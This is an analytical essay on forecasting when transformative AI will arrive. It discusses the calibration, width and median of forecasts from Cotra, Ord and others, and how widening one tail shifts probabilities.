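A wide forecast can still be centred on the wrong date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her 80% interval therefore runs from 2031 to some time after 2100. If transformative AI arrives in 2033, the interval will contain the arrival date, but the median will have been 19 years too late.

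Yudkowsky raised this problem three months before Ord's essay. In his view, conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 doesn't excuse a median 30 years away, especially at an organisation whose beliefs decide which projects get funded. He compares such a forecast to an expert aboard a sinking ship telling the passengers that there is a 10% chance of serious flooding within a week.

One commenter answered that nobody can call the dates bad yet, because AGI hasn't arrived. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's definition of transformative AI is unusually demanding, since it requires AI that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. He still considers a median of around 2050 reasonable under that definition, and his own is about 2045.

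Yudkowsky is right that widening a forecast can't correct a misplaced centre. The widened forecast in the example gives a 35% chance of arrival within ten years, while the shifted one gives 50%. But his example doesn't show that Cotra's centre was wrong, because that depends on the definition and on events that haven't happened.

### Whether forecasters are still too late

The case for shifting AI forecasts earlier is that several groups of forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress since 2021, even after earlier surprises. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026. He now thinks he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up further. Repeated underestimates like these put the centre of a forecast too late, and widening the forecast equally in both directions doesn't correct that. In the invented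 example, widening lowers the chance of arrival within 25 years from 83% to 68%, although past milestones had mostly come sooner than expected.

Cotra's report shows how leaving out one assumption can shift a forecast's median. Tom Davidson published a version in 2023 that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Astral Codex Ten reports that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Widening the range without adding this feedback would have left the median at 2053.

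The opposite worry is that forecasters have already corrected themselves. Researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence has moved 19 years earlier since 2016, to 2042. Suppose someone concludes from the older forecasts that AI takes two thirds of the predicted time, and applies that ratio to the latest median, which was about 17 years away when researchers answered. The date becomes 2036. If the respondents had already allowed for their past underestimates of progress, this correction adjusts for the same error twice. Forecasters overshot in a similar way on FrontierMath after o3.

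Not all recent evidence favours earlier dates. The AI Futures Project estimated in July 2026 that progress was running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from its earlier estimate of 65%. Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's benchmark would suggest. His evidence supports later dates only for milestones that depend on such work, and it doesn't make the benchmark forecasts that were too low any more accurate.

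The right shift therefore depends on whose forecast it is. Forecasters still using a method that underestimated progress in several separate periods have good reason to move their dates earlier. There is much less reason to do so for those who have already moved their dates much earlier since 2022, or who start from an aggressive scenario.

### What too much width costs

A forecaster who always gives a very wide range will score worse than she could. Suppose her errors have a standard deviation of *σ* but she states twice that. Her 80% intervals will contain 99% of outcomes, and her average log score will be 0.32 worse than if she had stated *σ*. Stating half of *σ* would lose 0.81, so a forecaster who is unsure of *σ* should lean towards a wider range. But widening a forecast can also lead to bad decisions. In the example, suppose the original forecast was right and the true chance of arrival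 within three years was 0.1%. The widened forecast would then lead the government to pay for an emergency plan that it would almost never need.

A forecast can also be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. A forecaster might give every AI milestone the same distribution, from folding laundry to running a company. If that distribution matches how long milestones take in general, 80% of outcomes will fall inside her 80% intervals, but readers can't learn from her forecasts which milestone will come first.

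Suppose waiting times for all milestones have a median of 15 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log scale. A forecaster who uses this distribution for every milestone always gives an 80% interval of 2 to 103 years. A second forecaster studies each milestone and reduces the standard deviation of her errors to 1.0, so her 80% interval for a milestone she expects in 15 years is 4 to 54 years. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the second assigns 1.5 times as much probability density to the actual outcome, on geometric average.

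The aim is therefore the narrowest range that remains calibrated. A forecaster can look for it by setting the width on older forecasts and testing it on newer ones, as Kaack and colleagues did for energy. New information is useful if it lets her narrow the intervals and they still contain about 80% of the newer outcomes. If coverage drops when she narrows them, the information has only made her more confident.

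Ord's range of 3 to 100 years is wide, but a government can still use the forecast because it gives a one-in-five chance that AI will come within five years. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding that such a forecaster has no idea when AI will come, and he considers this summary close but a little unfair.

### Widening one tail

Widening doesn't have to be symmetrical. A forecaster can keep half the probability on each side of her median and use a different standard deviation for each half. The table shows examples for the original 15-year forecast. The median stays at 15 years in every row, and the wider tails use a standard deviation of 1.08.

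| Tail widened | 80% interval | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.5–30 years | 0.1% | 23% | 83% |
| Later | 7.5–60 years | 0.1% | 23% | 68% |
| Earlier | 4–30 years | 7% | 35% | 83% |
| Both | 4–60 years | 7% | 35% | 68% |

The early and late tails have different causes, so a forecaster should set their widths separately. The possibility that AI will greatly speed up AI research is a reason to widen the earlier tail. Ord's reasons for a long later tail, in the interview with Wiblin, include limits on how fast companies can keep increasing their computing power and the possibility that AGI needs new ideas. None of these reasons requires changing the median date, but widening only one tail does change the average. Widening only the later tail raises the average wait from 17 years to 28, which matters to anyone who budgets with averages.

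Ord's forecast has this kind of skew. His median was 12 years away when he wrote, so the early end of his interval is a quarter of the median and the late end is about eight times it. A curve built this way from his three numbers gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years, close to the one in five he states.

Widening a forecast's earlier tail without moving the median can only partly correct for past underestimates, because no more than half the probability can fall before the median. In the invented record, about two thirds of milestones arrived before their median dates, and only an earlier median can account for that.
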